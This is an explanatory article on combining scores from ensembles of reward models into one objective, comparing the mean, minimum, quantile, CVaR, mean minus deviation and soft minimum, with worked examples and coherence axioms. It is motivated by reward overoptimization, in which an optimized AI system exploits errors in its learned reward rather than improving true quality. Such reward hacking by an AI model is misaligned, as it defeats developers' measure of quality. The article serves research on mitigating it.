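# Minimum, quantile, CVaR or mean minus deviation: how to combine the scores of an ensemble into one objective

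## What are the candidate rules, and what do they do to the same scores?

In machine learning, an optimizer searches for the action or output with the highest score. The score often comes from a learned model. For language models, this is usually a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that score the same action or output. An optimizer needs one number to maximize, so someone has to choose an aggregation rule, a function that combines the members' scores into one. The obvious rule is the average. More cautious rules give extra weight to low scores or subtract a penalty when members disagree, and two of these rules can easily rank the same pair of actions or outputs in opposite order.

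### Why anyone would use several models

The case for using several models starts with overoptimization, which means pushing a learned score so high that true quality stops improving or gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller proxy models learned from those labels, and the optimizer used only the proxy's scores. As optimization went on, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. This happens partly because a proxy score is true quality plus some error, so a search for high scores finds large errors along with high quality. In the simplest case, where error and quality are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each extra point of proxy score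 brings only half a point of true quality on average. That would slow the gains but never reverse them, so the decline in the gold score must involve errors more harmful than those in this simple case.

More comparison data raises the best attainable gain, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that this gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were strictly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 percent.

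Disagreement among several models can show where their errors lie, which a single model can't do. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size that differed only in their random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that fix a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. On familiar data the models were almost equally accurate. The smallest ones averaged 65.8 percent on a summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But on two of the tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidate answers was best. The disagreement grew as training pushed the language model towards outputs that one reward model scored highly. So if one member of an ensemble gives an output a high score and the others give it low scores, the optimizer may have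 found that member's mistake.

Disagreement between members does not reveal an error that they all make in the same direction, because their scores still agree. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that such an error cannot be detected from the members' scores without an outside measure of quality or extra assumptions. This limit applies to every aggregation rule, because the rules use only the members' scores.

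### What the members can be

The ensemble that takes the least compute to train repeats the same training run with different seeds. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models this way, with the same data and settings. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the seed for pretraining, which takes much more compute, and this made the members more diverse. A recent recommender system, *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), starts its reward models from different initial weights and assigns them training batches in turn, so each learns from a different part of the data.

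Ensemble members can also be samples from a posterior distribution over the hypotheses that remain plausible given the evidence. For example, a person teaching a robot by demonstration may steer it around a rug to protect the rug, or just because they like that route, and the demonstration fits both explanations. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) draw a set of reward functions from such a posterior, each with its own probability, and optimize one policy against all of them.

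In a third kind of ensemble, the members are rival definitions of the goal or of a violation. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) use ethical theories as members and give each a credence, the degree of belief that the theory is right. Definitions of harm can also be members. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) separates causal definitions, under which a decision harms a person if it causes the harm, from counterfactual definitions, under which it harms her if she would have been better off without it. If a second, independent fault would have injured her just as badly anyway, the causal definition counts a violation and the counterfactual one does not, and no amount of training data on injuries will settle which definition to use. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine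 a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. Averaging their estimates of the probability of harm weights every member equally, so the correct member may be outnumbered. Taking the highest estimate gives an upper bound on the correct one.

These rules all assume that the members' scores share a common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a theory that counts in "micro-utils" would outweigh one that counts in "utils", and they doubt that some ethical theories share any scale. Reward models have a simpler version of this problem. Training on comparisons fixes only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so each member's scores for that prompt can be shifted by an arbitrary constant. If one member's scores for a prompt are all ten points lower than the others', the minimum is always that member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues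 therefore add a small penalty in training that pulls the scores for each pair towards zero, while Afrin and Shihab shift and rescale each member's scores using separate calibration data.

### The rules, one by one

An action receives N scores, one from each ensemble member, which we write in ascending order as s(1) ≤ s(2) ≤ … ≤ s(N). Each member has credence 1/N unless stated otherwise.

The **mean** is

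(s(1) + s(2) + … + s(N)) / N

and counts every member equally. With unequal credences, one multiplies each score by its member's credence and adds up the results. Coste and colleagues do not regard the mean as a cautious rule at all, since one member that badly overrates an output still lifts the total, even when the rest have it right.

The **minimum** is s(1), the lowest score that any ensemble member gives the action. It has no parameter to tune. In the reward-model literature it often appears as "worst-case optimization".

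The **quantile at level α** is the lowest score x for which the members scoring x or less have a combined credence of at least α. With ten equally weighted members and α = 0.2, that is s(2), the second-lowest score. In finance, it is called value at risk.

**CVaR at level α**, short for conditional value at risk, is the average of the lowest scores that together carry a share α of the credence. When αN is a whole number k, the formula is

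(s(1) + … + s(k)) / k

and with ten members and α = 0.2 it averages the lowest two. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, list its other names: expected shortfall, average value at risk and superquantile. When αN is not whole, they round it up for finite samples. The exact version counts the member on the boundary in part, so that α = 0.25 takes the lowest two of ten in full and half of the third. Javed and colleagues use a formula that handles this automatically and also works with unequal credences. In the present notation it is

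the maximum over v of: v − (1/α) × average of max(0, v − score)

where the quantile is a value of v that attains the maximum.

In finance and much of machine learning, these measures are written for losses, so "lowest" becomes "highest". The level that Javed and colleagues write as 0.8 is 0.2 in the convention above.

**Mean minus deviation** is

mean − λσ

where σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An action loses points to the extent that members disagree about it. Eisenstein and colleagues test this rule, and *OneTrans-GSR* uses it to score lists of recommendations. Coste and colleagues subtract the variance instead, giving mean − λσ², and the two are easy to confuse because both papers speak of penalizing disagreement. They behave differently. Double every score and σ doubles, but σ² goes up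 fourfold, so a λ that suits the variance on one scale is wrong on another. There is also a choice between dividing by N and by N − 1 when computing the spread. The figures below divide by N.

The **soft minimum** with sharpness t is

−(1/t) × ln( average of exp(−t × score) )

The exponential makes low scores count for much more than high ones in the average, and the logarithm then brings the result back to the original scale. With t near 0 the rule returns the mean, and with t very large it returns the minimum. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, write the same formula with β in place of 1/t, and expand it as a series:

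mean − (t/2) × σ² + further terms

The variance rule is this series cut off after its second term, with λ = t/2. The dropped terms are all zero if the scores follow a normal distribution, but they can be large for other distributions.

### Where the weight sits

The mean, minimum, quantile and CVaR are really one formula. Each is a weighted average of the ranked scores,

w(1) × s(1) + w(2) × s(2) + … + w(N) × s(N)

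with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For ten equal members and α = 0.2 the weights are:

| Rule | Lowest score | Second lowest | Each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantile | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The general form comes from *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001), which identifies the weights that give a sensible measure of financial risk, meaning one that satisfies four axioms. One axiom is that merging two portfolios must not create more risk than the two had separately. Acerbi proved that the axioms hold exactly when the weights are non-negative, sum to 1 and never increase from the worst outcome to the best. The mean, the minimum and CVaR meet these conditions, but the quantile does not, because it gives no weight to the lowest score and all of it to a better one.

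CVaR has the milder oddity of weighting all outcomes in the tail equally. *Exponential Spectral Risk Measures* (2011) observes that this suits only someone who is risk-neutral within the tail. Someone who minds the very worst outcome more would want weights that keep rising towards it.

Mean minus deviation and the soft minimum do not fit the table because no fixed set of weights reproduces them. In both, how much a low score matters depends on how far it lies from the others.

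### Ten members, two plans

Suppose ten ensemble members, each given equal credence, score two plans. Plan A gets 5 from all ten. Plan B gets 8 from nine and −10 from the tenth.

For plan A there is nothing to compute. When all members agree, the spread is zero and every rule returns the common score, 5. For plan B the mean is (9 × 8 − 10) / 10 = 6.2. Nine members lie 1.8 above that and one lies 16.2 below, which makes the variance 29.16 and the standard deviation 5.4. The gap below the mean, meaning how far a rule's result lies under the members' average, is a handy measure of caution:

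| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Gap below the mean for B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 6.2 | 0 | B |
| Minimum | 5 | −10 | 16.2 | A |
| Quantile, α = 0.2 | 5 | 8 | −1.8 | B |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 5 | −1 | 7.2 | A |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 5 | 0.8 | 5.4 | A |
| Soft minimum, t = 0.1 | 5 | 3.9 | 2.3 | A |

The quantile is one of the cautious rules, but it rates plan B higher than the plain average does. It returns the second-lowest score, 8, and would still do so if the lowest were −10,000 instead of −10. CVaR at the same level averages the two lowest scores, −10 and 8, and gives −1.

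The quantile and CVaR can differ this much even though they use the same α and most textbooks present them close together. CVaR is sometimes defined as the average of all scores at or below the quantile. This matches CVaR for continuous distributions, but Acerbi warns that it does not in general. In plan B, the quantile is 8 and all ten scores are at or below it, so this definition gives their mean, 6.2. A programmer who used it would choose plan B.

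The ranking also depends on the settings. Plan A ranks first under CVaR for any α below 0.6, but under the quantile only when α is 0.1 or less. Mean minus deviation switches to A once λ passes about 0.22. The soft minimum switches at a sharpness t of about 0.06, so the table's value of 0.1 is only modestly cautious. At t = 1, the soft minimum is already −7.7.

The variance rule can produce a value outside the range of the scores. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments (which draw n answers and keep the highest-scoring one), plan B gets −8.4. With λ = 1 it gets −23, although no member scored it below −10. The soft minimum with the matching sharpness, t = 2, gives −8.8. Hahami and colleagues show the same effect in an ensemble of ten where eight members give high scores and two give low ones, and argue that no distribution over the members' scores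 could justify such a result. Subtracting the standard deviation can also give a value below the lowest score, but for plan B this happens only when λ is above 3.

Credences also matter for every rule except the minimum. If the dissenting member of plan B has a credence of 0.02 instead of 0.1, and the other nine share the rest equally, the mean rises to 7.6, CVaR at 0.2 to 6.2, and the mean minus one standard deviation to 5.1, so all three now put plan B first. The minimum stays at −10 and would stay there even at a credence of one in a million, which makes this rule a true veto.

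Comparing two finished plans using ten fixed scores is an easy test of a rule, and three other tests are harder. The first is changing the number of members, because a rule that is mildly cautious with five may become very cautious with fifty, or no more cautious at all. The second is a single wrong member, since the −10 might be the only correct warning or might come from a fault in the tenth model. The third is whether the rule gives useful gradients. Training usually improves a policy by small steps in the direction that raises the score, and a rule that ranks two plans well may still give a poor direction.

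## What does each rule assume about how the members could be wrong?

The mean is only as reliable as the credences used to weight it. Giving ten members a credence of 0.1 each amounts to guessing that they are all equally likely to be right, and a cautious rule protects against that guess being wrong. For most of the rules, we can state exactly how much protection they give by imagining an adversary who sees the scores and moves credence between members to make the weighted average as low as possible. The rule's result is the value that remains after these moves. The rules differ in how much credence the adversary may move, or in the penalty for moving it.

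Below, p(i) is the initial credence in member i, q(i) is its weight after the adversary's move, and s(i) is its score. The new weights add up to 1, and none may be negative unless stated otherwise. If the adversary can't move any weight, the objective is the mean score.

### Free moves and capped moves

Under the minimum, the adversary can choose any weights, so it puts all the weight on the member with the lowest score. The original credences have no effect on the result. A developer who uses the minimum acts as though any member could be the only one that is right, with no information about which.

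CVaR at level α caps each member's weight q(i) at p(i)/α. With ten equal members and α = 0.2, the cap is 0.5. Nine members score plan B at 8 and one scores it at −10, so the adversary puts 0.5 on the dissenter and the other 0.5 on members that scored 8, which gives −1. Löhr and colleagues give this form of CVaR for probability distributions in general. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, use it to train one model on several objectives, and note that the cap is the only difference between CVaR's adversary and the minimum's. With N equal members, the cap has no effect once α is 1/N or less, and CVaR equals the minimum. CVaR therefore suits someone who thinks the credences are roughly right and that none of them is too low by more than a factor of 1/α.

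Javed and colleagues soften this further by maximizing a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. With equal weights, the adversary must leave each member at least half its credence, and plan B scores 2.6.

No set of permitted moves reproduces the quantile. Each weighted average is linear in the scores, so the lowest of them is always concave, which means that a blend of two lists of scores never gets a lower result than the same blend of their two results. The quantile is not concave, since a blend of two plans can have a lower quantile than either plan alone. To get the quantile, one discards the most pessimistic members, as many as possible while their combined credence stays below α, and takes the minimum of the rest. With ten equal members and α = 0.2, one member is discarded. This makes sense if the most likely fault is a false alarm.

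### Moves at a price

With the soft minimum the adversary has no cap but pays for every move. The price depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(q, p) = sum of q(i) × ln( q(i) / p(i) )

It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Putting all the weight on one of ten equal members gives ln 10, about 2.3. The adversary chooses the weights that minimize

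sum of q(i) × s(i) + (1/t) × KL(q, p)

and a small t makes moves expensive. To solve this, let Z be the average of exp(−t × score) under the original credences, and consider the weights

q\*(i) = p(i) × exp(−t × s(i)) / Z

They add up to 1, because Z is the sum of the numerators. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

s(i) = −(1/t) × ln( q\*(i) / p(i) ) − (1/t) × ln Z

Put this into the adversary's total and the p(i) cancel, which leaves

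(1/t) × KL(q, q\*) − (1/t) × ln Z

The adversary controls only the first term, which can't be negative and is zero when q equals q\*. The adversary's best choice is therefore q\*, which gives −(1/t) × ln Z, the soft minimum.

For plan B with t = 0.1, the adversary raises the dissenter's weight from 0.1 to 0.40. This lowers the weighted average to 0.8 but adds a penalty of 3.1, so the total is 3.9. With t = 1, the adversary puts almost all the weight on the dissenter, the penalty is only 2.3, and the total is −7.7.

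Hahami and colleagues derive the formula from the same adversary, with β = 1/t setting the penalty for changing the credences. The rule approaches the mean as β grows, because the adversary then barely changes the credences, and the minimum as β approaches zero, because the adversary can then change them freely. For values in between, the rule allows for large errors in the credences but gives larger errors less weight.

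They also derive the opposite rule. If the probability of an output being optimal is proportional to exp(score/β), then averaging this over the uncertainty about the score, as Bayes' rule would suggest, gives β × ln( average of exp(score/β) ). This is the soft minimum formula without its two minus signs. It never lies below the mean, so disagreement raises an action's score, and plan B gets 7.1 instead of the soft minimum's 3.9. The ten scores give no reason to prefer either formula. Hahami and colleagues choose the pessimistic one because they want to stop an optimizer from exploiting errors in the reward model.

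### A limit on squared changes

Mean minus deviation comes from a limit on another measure of distance, the chi-square divergence:

χ²(q, p) = sum of (q(i) − p(i))² / p(i)

The adversary may choose any weights for which this is at most λ². Let r(i) be the relative change in member i's credence, so that r = 0.5 means 50 percent more. The chi-square divergence is then the average of r², and the average of r is zero because gains and losses of credence balance. After the move, the weighted average of the scores is

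mean + average of r(i) × (s(i) − mean)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the second term can't go below −λσ, and it gets there when

r(i) = −λ × (s(i) − mean) / σ

Each member's credence rises in proportion to how far its score is below the mean, or falls in proportion to how far it is above. For plan B with λ = 1, the dissenter's credence rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the combined score is 0.8.

However, this formula for r(i) gives a member negative weight if its score is more than σ/λ above the mean, because r(i) is then below −1. An adversary who only moves credence between members could not do this, since they cannot take more credence from a member than it has.

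If five members score an action 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 4. With λ = 1, mean minus deviation gives 3 − 4 = −1, which is below every member's score. The implied weights are 0.3 for each member that scored 1 and −0.2 for the member that scored 11, so the highest score counts against the action. Lowering the 11 to 1 would raise the result from −1 to 1, so the rule violates monotonicity, the requirement that raising a score never lowers the result. The rule also ranks this action below one that all five members score at 0, even though every member scores this action higher.

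### How large λ can be

For N equal members, mean minus deviation is monotone if and only if λ is at most 1/√(N − 1). One half of the proof needs only an example. Let all members but one score 0, and let the last one score some positive number a. The mean is a/N and the standard deviation is a√(N − 1)/N, which gives

mean − λσ = (a/N) × (1 − λ√(N − 1))

If λ is above the limit, the bracket is negative, so the result is below 0, the lowest score, and raising a lowers it further.

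For the other half, one has to know how far above the mean a single score can lie. Suppose it lies z standard deviations above. The other N − 1 scores must then lie z below in total, and the sum of their squared distances is smallest when they share this equally, at z²/(N − 1). In these units the squared distances of all N members add up to N, so

z² + z²/(N − 1) ≤ N

and z can be at most √(N − 1). If λ is within the limit, λz never exceeds 1 and no weight is negative. The chi-square account then holds for any scores. The result is a genuine weighted average, so it can't fall below the minimum. And since q(i) is also the rate at which the result changes as member i's score rises, raising a score can't lower the result.

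The limit is 0.5 for five members, 1/3 for ten and 1/7 for fifty. (It is 1/√N if one divides by N − 1 when computing the spread.) With unequal credences, the limit is √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the smallest credence. A coefficient of 1 is safe only with two members of equal credence. It caused no trouble for plan B because plan B's outlier is low. With nine low scores and one high one, the result drops below the lowest score once λ exceeds 1/3, instead of 3 when the outlier is low.

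Han, Wang and Wu (2023) prove a general version of this for continuous distributions in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*. Subtracting a multiple of a measure of spread from the mean keeps a rule monotone only if the penalty never exceeds the distance from the mean to the worst outcome. The standard deviation fails this condition for every positive λ, because a rare enough good outcome can make the standard deviation larger than that distance by any factor. The gap between the mean and CVaR meets this condition with any coefficient up to 1, and subtracting it gives the blend of mean and CVaR that Javed and colleagues use.

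### The variance penalty and its default coefficient

The variance rule of Coste and colleagues, mean − λσ², has the same kind of adversary, except that the adversary pays χ²/(4λ) and has no fixed limit. Member i's weight comes out as

p(i) × (1 − 2λ × (s(i) − mean))

which is negative for any member that scores more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. At λ = 0.5 that is a single point. No positive λ is safe for all scores, since the scores can always spread further apart. The five scores above get 3 − 8 = −5.

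The variance rule matches the soft minimum exactly when the uncertainty about the score is normally distributed, and Hahami and colleagues use this match to suggest a value for λ. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with a coefficient also written β. Using the same value for the adversary's coefficient gives λ = 1/(2β), so λ needs no separate tuning. This choice has some logic, since a model that is free to drift further gets a larger penalty for disagreement. But Hahami and colleagues say that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal, so the default is a convention.

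In an ensemble of eight high scores and two low ones, the variance rule falls below the lowest score once the two groups are more than 10β apart, so with β = 0.1 any gap above one point is enough. The soft minimum never falls below the lowest score, because the logarithm in the KL divergence is undefined for negative weights. For small changes in the weights, the KL divergence is about half the chi-square divergence. The variance rule uses that approximation for changes of every size and allows negative weights.

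Whether a result below every member's score is a mistake depends on what the members are. If they make up the complete list of hypotheses, the truth is one of their scores, so a lower result is always a mistake. If they are a sample from a wider range of possible models, as with reward models trained from different seeds, the truth may well lie below all of their scores, and a normal curve fitted to those scores puts some probability there. But this doesn't justify a result below 1 for the scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 11. The 11 widens the fitted curve in both directions, so a sign that the action might be much better than average becomes a sign that it might be much worse, only because the curve is assumed to be symmetric. Hahami and colleagues count results below every member's score as too pessimistic, but they still recommend the variance rule for ensembles of three to ten members, because features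 such as skewness are hard to estimate from so few scores. With five members, though, the estimated variance already has a relative error of about 71 percent.

One repair is to keep the chi-square penalty but forbid negative weights. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) describes this version, which goes back to work by Maccheroni and colleagues in 2009. With λ = 0.5, the five scores now combine to 1.125 instead of −5. Raising a score can no longer lower the result, but it may leave the result unchanged. For example, the member that scored 11 has a weight of zero, and would still have a weight of zero if it had scored 1,000.

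### The coherence axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed the four axioms for measures of financial risk that Acerbi later used, and called measures that satisfy all four coherent. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, apply the theory to values instead of risks, which is the form needed for scores:

- Monotonicity: if every member scores plan X at least as high as plan Y, X's result is at least as high as Y's.
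- Shift: adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the result.
- Scale: multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies the result by that number.
- Addition: if one adds the scores of two plans member by member, the result for the sum is at least the sum of the two results.

| Rule | Monotonicity | Shift | Scale | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, minimum, CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
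| Quantile | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mean − λσ | only if λ ≤ 1/√(N − 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean − λσ² | no | yes | no | no |
| Soft minimum | yes | yes | no | no |

A rule satisfies all four axioms exactly when it equals the lowest weighted average of the scores over some fixed set of credences. A coherent rule therefore assumes an adversary who can choose any credences in that set without penalty. Penalizing the adversary for changing the credences breaks the scale axiom, because doubling the scores doubles the possible gain from a change but leaves the penalty the same.

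Because the soft minimum fails the scale axiom, rescaling the scores can change which plan ranks first. With t = 0.1, plan A, which all ten members score 5, gets 5 and plan B gets 3.9. If every score is halved, plan A gets 2.5 and plan B gets 2.6, so plan B ranks first. A developer who changes the units of the scores has to change t to match. Mathematicians who want to keep the soft minimum replace the scale and addition axioms with concavity, and call the larger family convex risk measures.

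Some of these axioms matter more than others for ensembles. The addition axiom makes sense for portfolios, which an investor can merge, but we don't add together two answers to the same prompt. Violating the scale axiom is a nuisance that recalibration can manage. Violating monotonicity is more dangerous, because an optimizer searches for high results and picks an action that every member scores lower than an alternative if the rule gives that action a higher result.

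### The case for a minimum over priors

The minimum also has a justification from decision theory, based on people's choices. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1989) begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability for urn B explains this, since both black and red would need a chance below one half.

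Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the person has in mind a set of probability distributions, called priors, and values each bet by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 30 to 70 percent, a bet on either colour is worth $30 at worst, compared with $50 for urn A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that someone's preferences take this form if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Three are standard: the person can rank all options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every possible state is at least as good overall. The other two depart from the usual theory. Certainty-independence requires that mixing two options with the same sure thing never changes which of them the person prefers. Uncertainty aversion requires that a mixture of two equally good options is at least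 as good as either. A mixture can be better because it hedges. For example, half a bet on black combined with half a bet on red from urn B pays $50 whatever the draw. In the proof, they construct a function with the same four properties that Artzner and colleagues later required of a risk measure.

If each member of an ensemble is a probability model, and its score is an action's expected utility under that model, then taking the minimum over members is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. But their theorem doesn't favor the minimum, which lets an adversary move credence freely among members, over the mean or CVaR. Those rules also satisfy the axioms when credences over members are treated as the priors. The mean then uses a set with only one assignment of credences, and CVaR uses the set of assignments in which no member's weight exceeds a cap. The theorem also doesn't help a developer decide which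 models to include, because it derives the set of priors from a person's preferences, not from evidence.

The main objection to the minimum rule is that it ignores how credible each prior is. Any prior in the set can determine the result, whether it is nearly certain or barely plausible, while a prior just outside the set has no effect. In an ensemble, one absurd member can rule out every good plan by giving it a low score. Javed and colleagues cite earlier work in which worst-case reasoning over reward functions led to overly pessimistic evaluations, so they weight each hypothesis by its probability and use CVaR.

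Smooth models of ambiguity answer the objection by keeping the credences and penalizing the adversary for departing from them. The soft minimum is one of these models. Its penalty for moving all the weight to a member with credence p is ln(1/p)/t, so an implausible member matters only when its score is very bad. But this protection is limited, because the penalty grows only logarithmically as the credence falls. Suppose the member that scores plan B at −10 has a credence of one in a million. CVaR at α = 0.2 can multiply that credence by at most five, so the result stays within a thousandth of 8. The soft minimum with t = 1 gives 3.8, which is more than four points lower. Setting t = 0.1 removes this loss, but also much of the caution towards plausible members.

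Confidence-based models use credibility to decide which priors enter the set. Löhr and colleagues keep every hypothesis whose likelihood is at least a chosen fraction of the best one's, and guard against the worst case among those. With plenty of data, this set is approximately a statistical confidence region. In their classifier, the set is a ball around the best estimate. Its radius, measured in KL divergence, is ln(1/fraction) divided by the amount of training evidence near the input. For a fraction of 0.1, the equivalent of ten close examples gives a radius of 0.23 and a thousand give 0.0023, so the worst case can lie furthest from the best estimate where data are scarce.

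The cut-off is still sharp, and a hypothesis that barely passes it counts as much as the best one. The method also needs data that bear on the hypotheses. Rival definitions of harm or rival ethical theories don't assign probabilities to observations, so there are no likelihoods to compare. Credences in them have to come from somebody's judgement, and a developer with no basis for that judgement has to return to the plain minimum, which gives every member a veto.

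## How much more cautious does each rule become as members are added?

Under the minimum, each new member can lower the result but never raise it. To see how fast it falls, suppose the members' scores for an action are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Real members' scores are neither independent nor exactly normal, but under this assumption the average gap between a rule's result and the distribution's mean is a multiple of σ that depends only on the rule and the number of members, N.

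### The minimum under normal scores

With two members, the minimum score is below the mean by half the difference between the two scores. Two independent normal scores with standard deviation σ differ by 2σ/√π on average, so the minimum is on average σ/√π, or 0.56σ, below the mean.

With more members, all N scores fall below x with probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the probability that one standard normal variable falls below x. The derivative of Φ(x)^N is the probability density of the highest score, and *New Potential-Based Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2019) computes the average of that score by numerical integration. *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls* (2019) remarks that no closed form seems to exist for general N, but for five members the average is 5/(2π^1.5) × arccos(−23/27), or about 1.16. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the lowest score is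 on average as far below the mean as the highest is above it.

A short proof in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) shows how the gap grows. Let x(i) be the distance of member i's score below the true mean. For any positive δ,

largest x ≤ (1/δ) × ln( sum of exp(δ × x(i)) )

because the sum contains the largest term. Now average both sides over many ensembles. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and for a normal variable exp(δx) averages exp(δ²σ²/2), which gives

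average gap ≤ (ln N)/δ + δσ²/2

The right side is smallest at δ = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). For independent scores, the gap is also at least σ√(ln N / (π ln 2)), with equality for two members. The gap therefore grows without limit, but very slowly. It is about twice as large with 500 members as with ten, and it takes roughly 18,000 members to reach 4σ.

The upper bound is loose for ensembles of ordinary size. At N = 10 it gives 2.15σ, and the true figure is 1.54σ. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use a better approximation from the statistician J. P. Royston:

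gap ≈ σ × Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) )

The approximation puts the expected minimum 1.56σ below the mean for ten members and 3.03σ below it for 500, close to the exact values of 1.54σ and 3.04σ. An and colleagues conclude that taking the minimum resembles subtracting λσ from the mean, with a λ that depends on N, but the resemblance holds only on average. The minimum is monotone for any N, whereas with ten members mean − λσ is monotone only up to λ = 1/3, far below the 1.54 needed to match the expected minimum.

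### Rules that settle

The quantile, CVaR and mean minus deviation all approach a fixed gap:

| Members | Minimum | Quantile, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.41 | 1.64 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.30 | 1.73 | 0.99 |
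| 500 | 3.04 | 1.29 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| No limit on N | unbounded | 1.28 | 1.75 | 1 |

The limits are fixed properties of the normal distribution. One tenth of the distribution lies more than 1.28σ below the mean, and the average of that tenth is 1.75σ below the mean. Adding members only makes the estimates of these limits more precise.

The soft minimum's average gap below the mean also approaches a limit, tσ²/2, but with a large t it takes an enormous ensemble to get close. With t = 4/σ, the limit is 2σ. The average of exp(−t × score) then depends mainly on scores about 4σ below the mean, and only about one member in 30,000 scores that low. Ten members can't produce an average gap of 2σ, because the soft minimum never falls below the minimum, which for ten members is on average less than 2σ below the mean.

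Adding members lowers the expected minimum in proportion to σ, so actions with a larger σ lose more and the ranking can change. Suppose a familiar action has a mean score of 5 with σ = 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has a mean of 7 with σ = 2. With five members, the minimum averages 4.4 for the familiar action and 4.7 for the unfamiliar one. With ten, it averages 4.2 and 3.9, so the order flips without any change to an explicit caution setting. With 500, it averages 3.5 and 0.9. Under mean minus one standard deviation, the unfamiliar action ranks higher at every ensemble size, and a developer who wants more caution has to raise λ.

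### Small ensembles

The minimum, the quantile and CVaR have the same gap in the first three rows of the table because they are the same rule whenever α is at most 1/N. With five reward models, for example, CVaR at α = 0.1 is identical to the minimum, so an experiment comparing the two tests only one rule.

Above that size, sample CVaR is still less cautious on average than CVaR for the whole distribution. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) estimates CVaR from samples with the formula that Javed and colleagues use, written for costs. For scores, that formula takes the maximum over v. With a finite sample, the maximization can fit v to chance variation in that sample, which makes the result a little too high. For normal scores and α = 0.1, the gap is 1.54σ with ten members, 12 percent less than the 1.75σ for the whole distribution.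 With 100 members the shortfall is under 2 percent.

The same reasoning shows that the average gap can't shrink as members are added. Leaving out each of the N members in turn gives N smaller ensembles. The full ensemble has to use a single v, while each smaller ensemble can use its own best one, so CVaR for the full ensemble is at most the average of CVaR over the smaller ones. Similar arguments work for the soft minimum and for mean minus deviation. These arguments assume only that the members are interchangeable before anyone sees their scores, so the scores don't have to be normally distributed.

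Adding a member can make the quantile less cautious. At α = 0.1 with ten members, the quantile is the lowest score and the gap is 1.54σ. With eleven, it is the second lowest and the gap drops to 1.06σ. The version of CVaR that rounds αN up has the same fault, though Pariente and Indelman treat it as equivalent to the exact version. With eleven members, the rounded version averages the two lowest scores and its gap falls to 1.32σ, while the exact version's gap stays at 1.54σ.

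### Other tails

How fast the minimum falls depends on how often members give very low scores. In units of the standard deviation, its average gap is:

| Distribution of scores | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between two limits | 1.42 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Normal | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.04 |
| Exponential tail of low scores | 1.93 | 4.19 | 5.79 |
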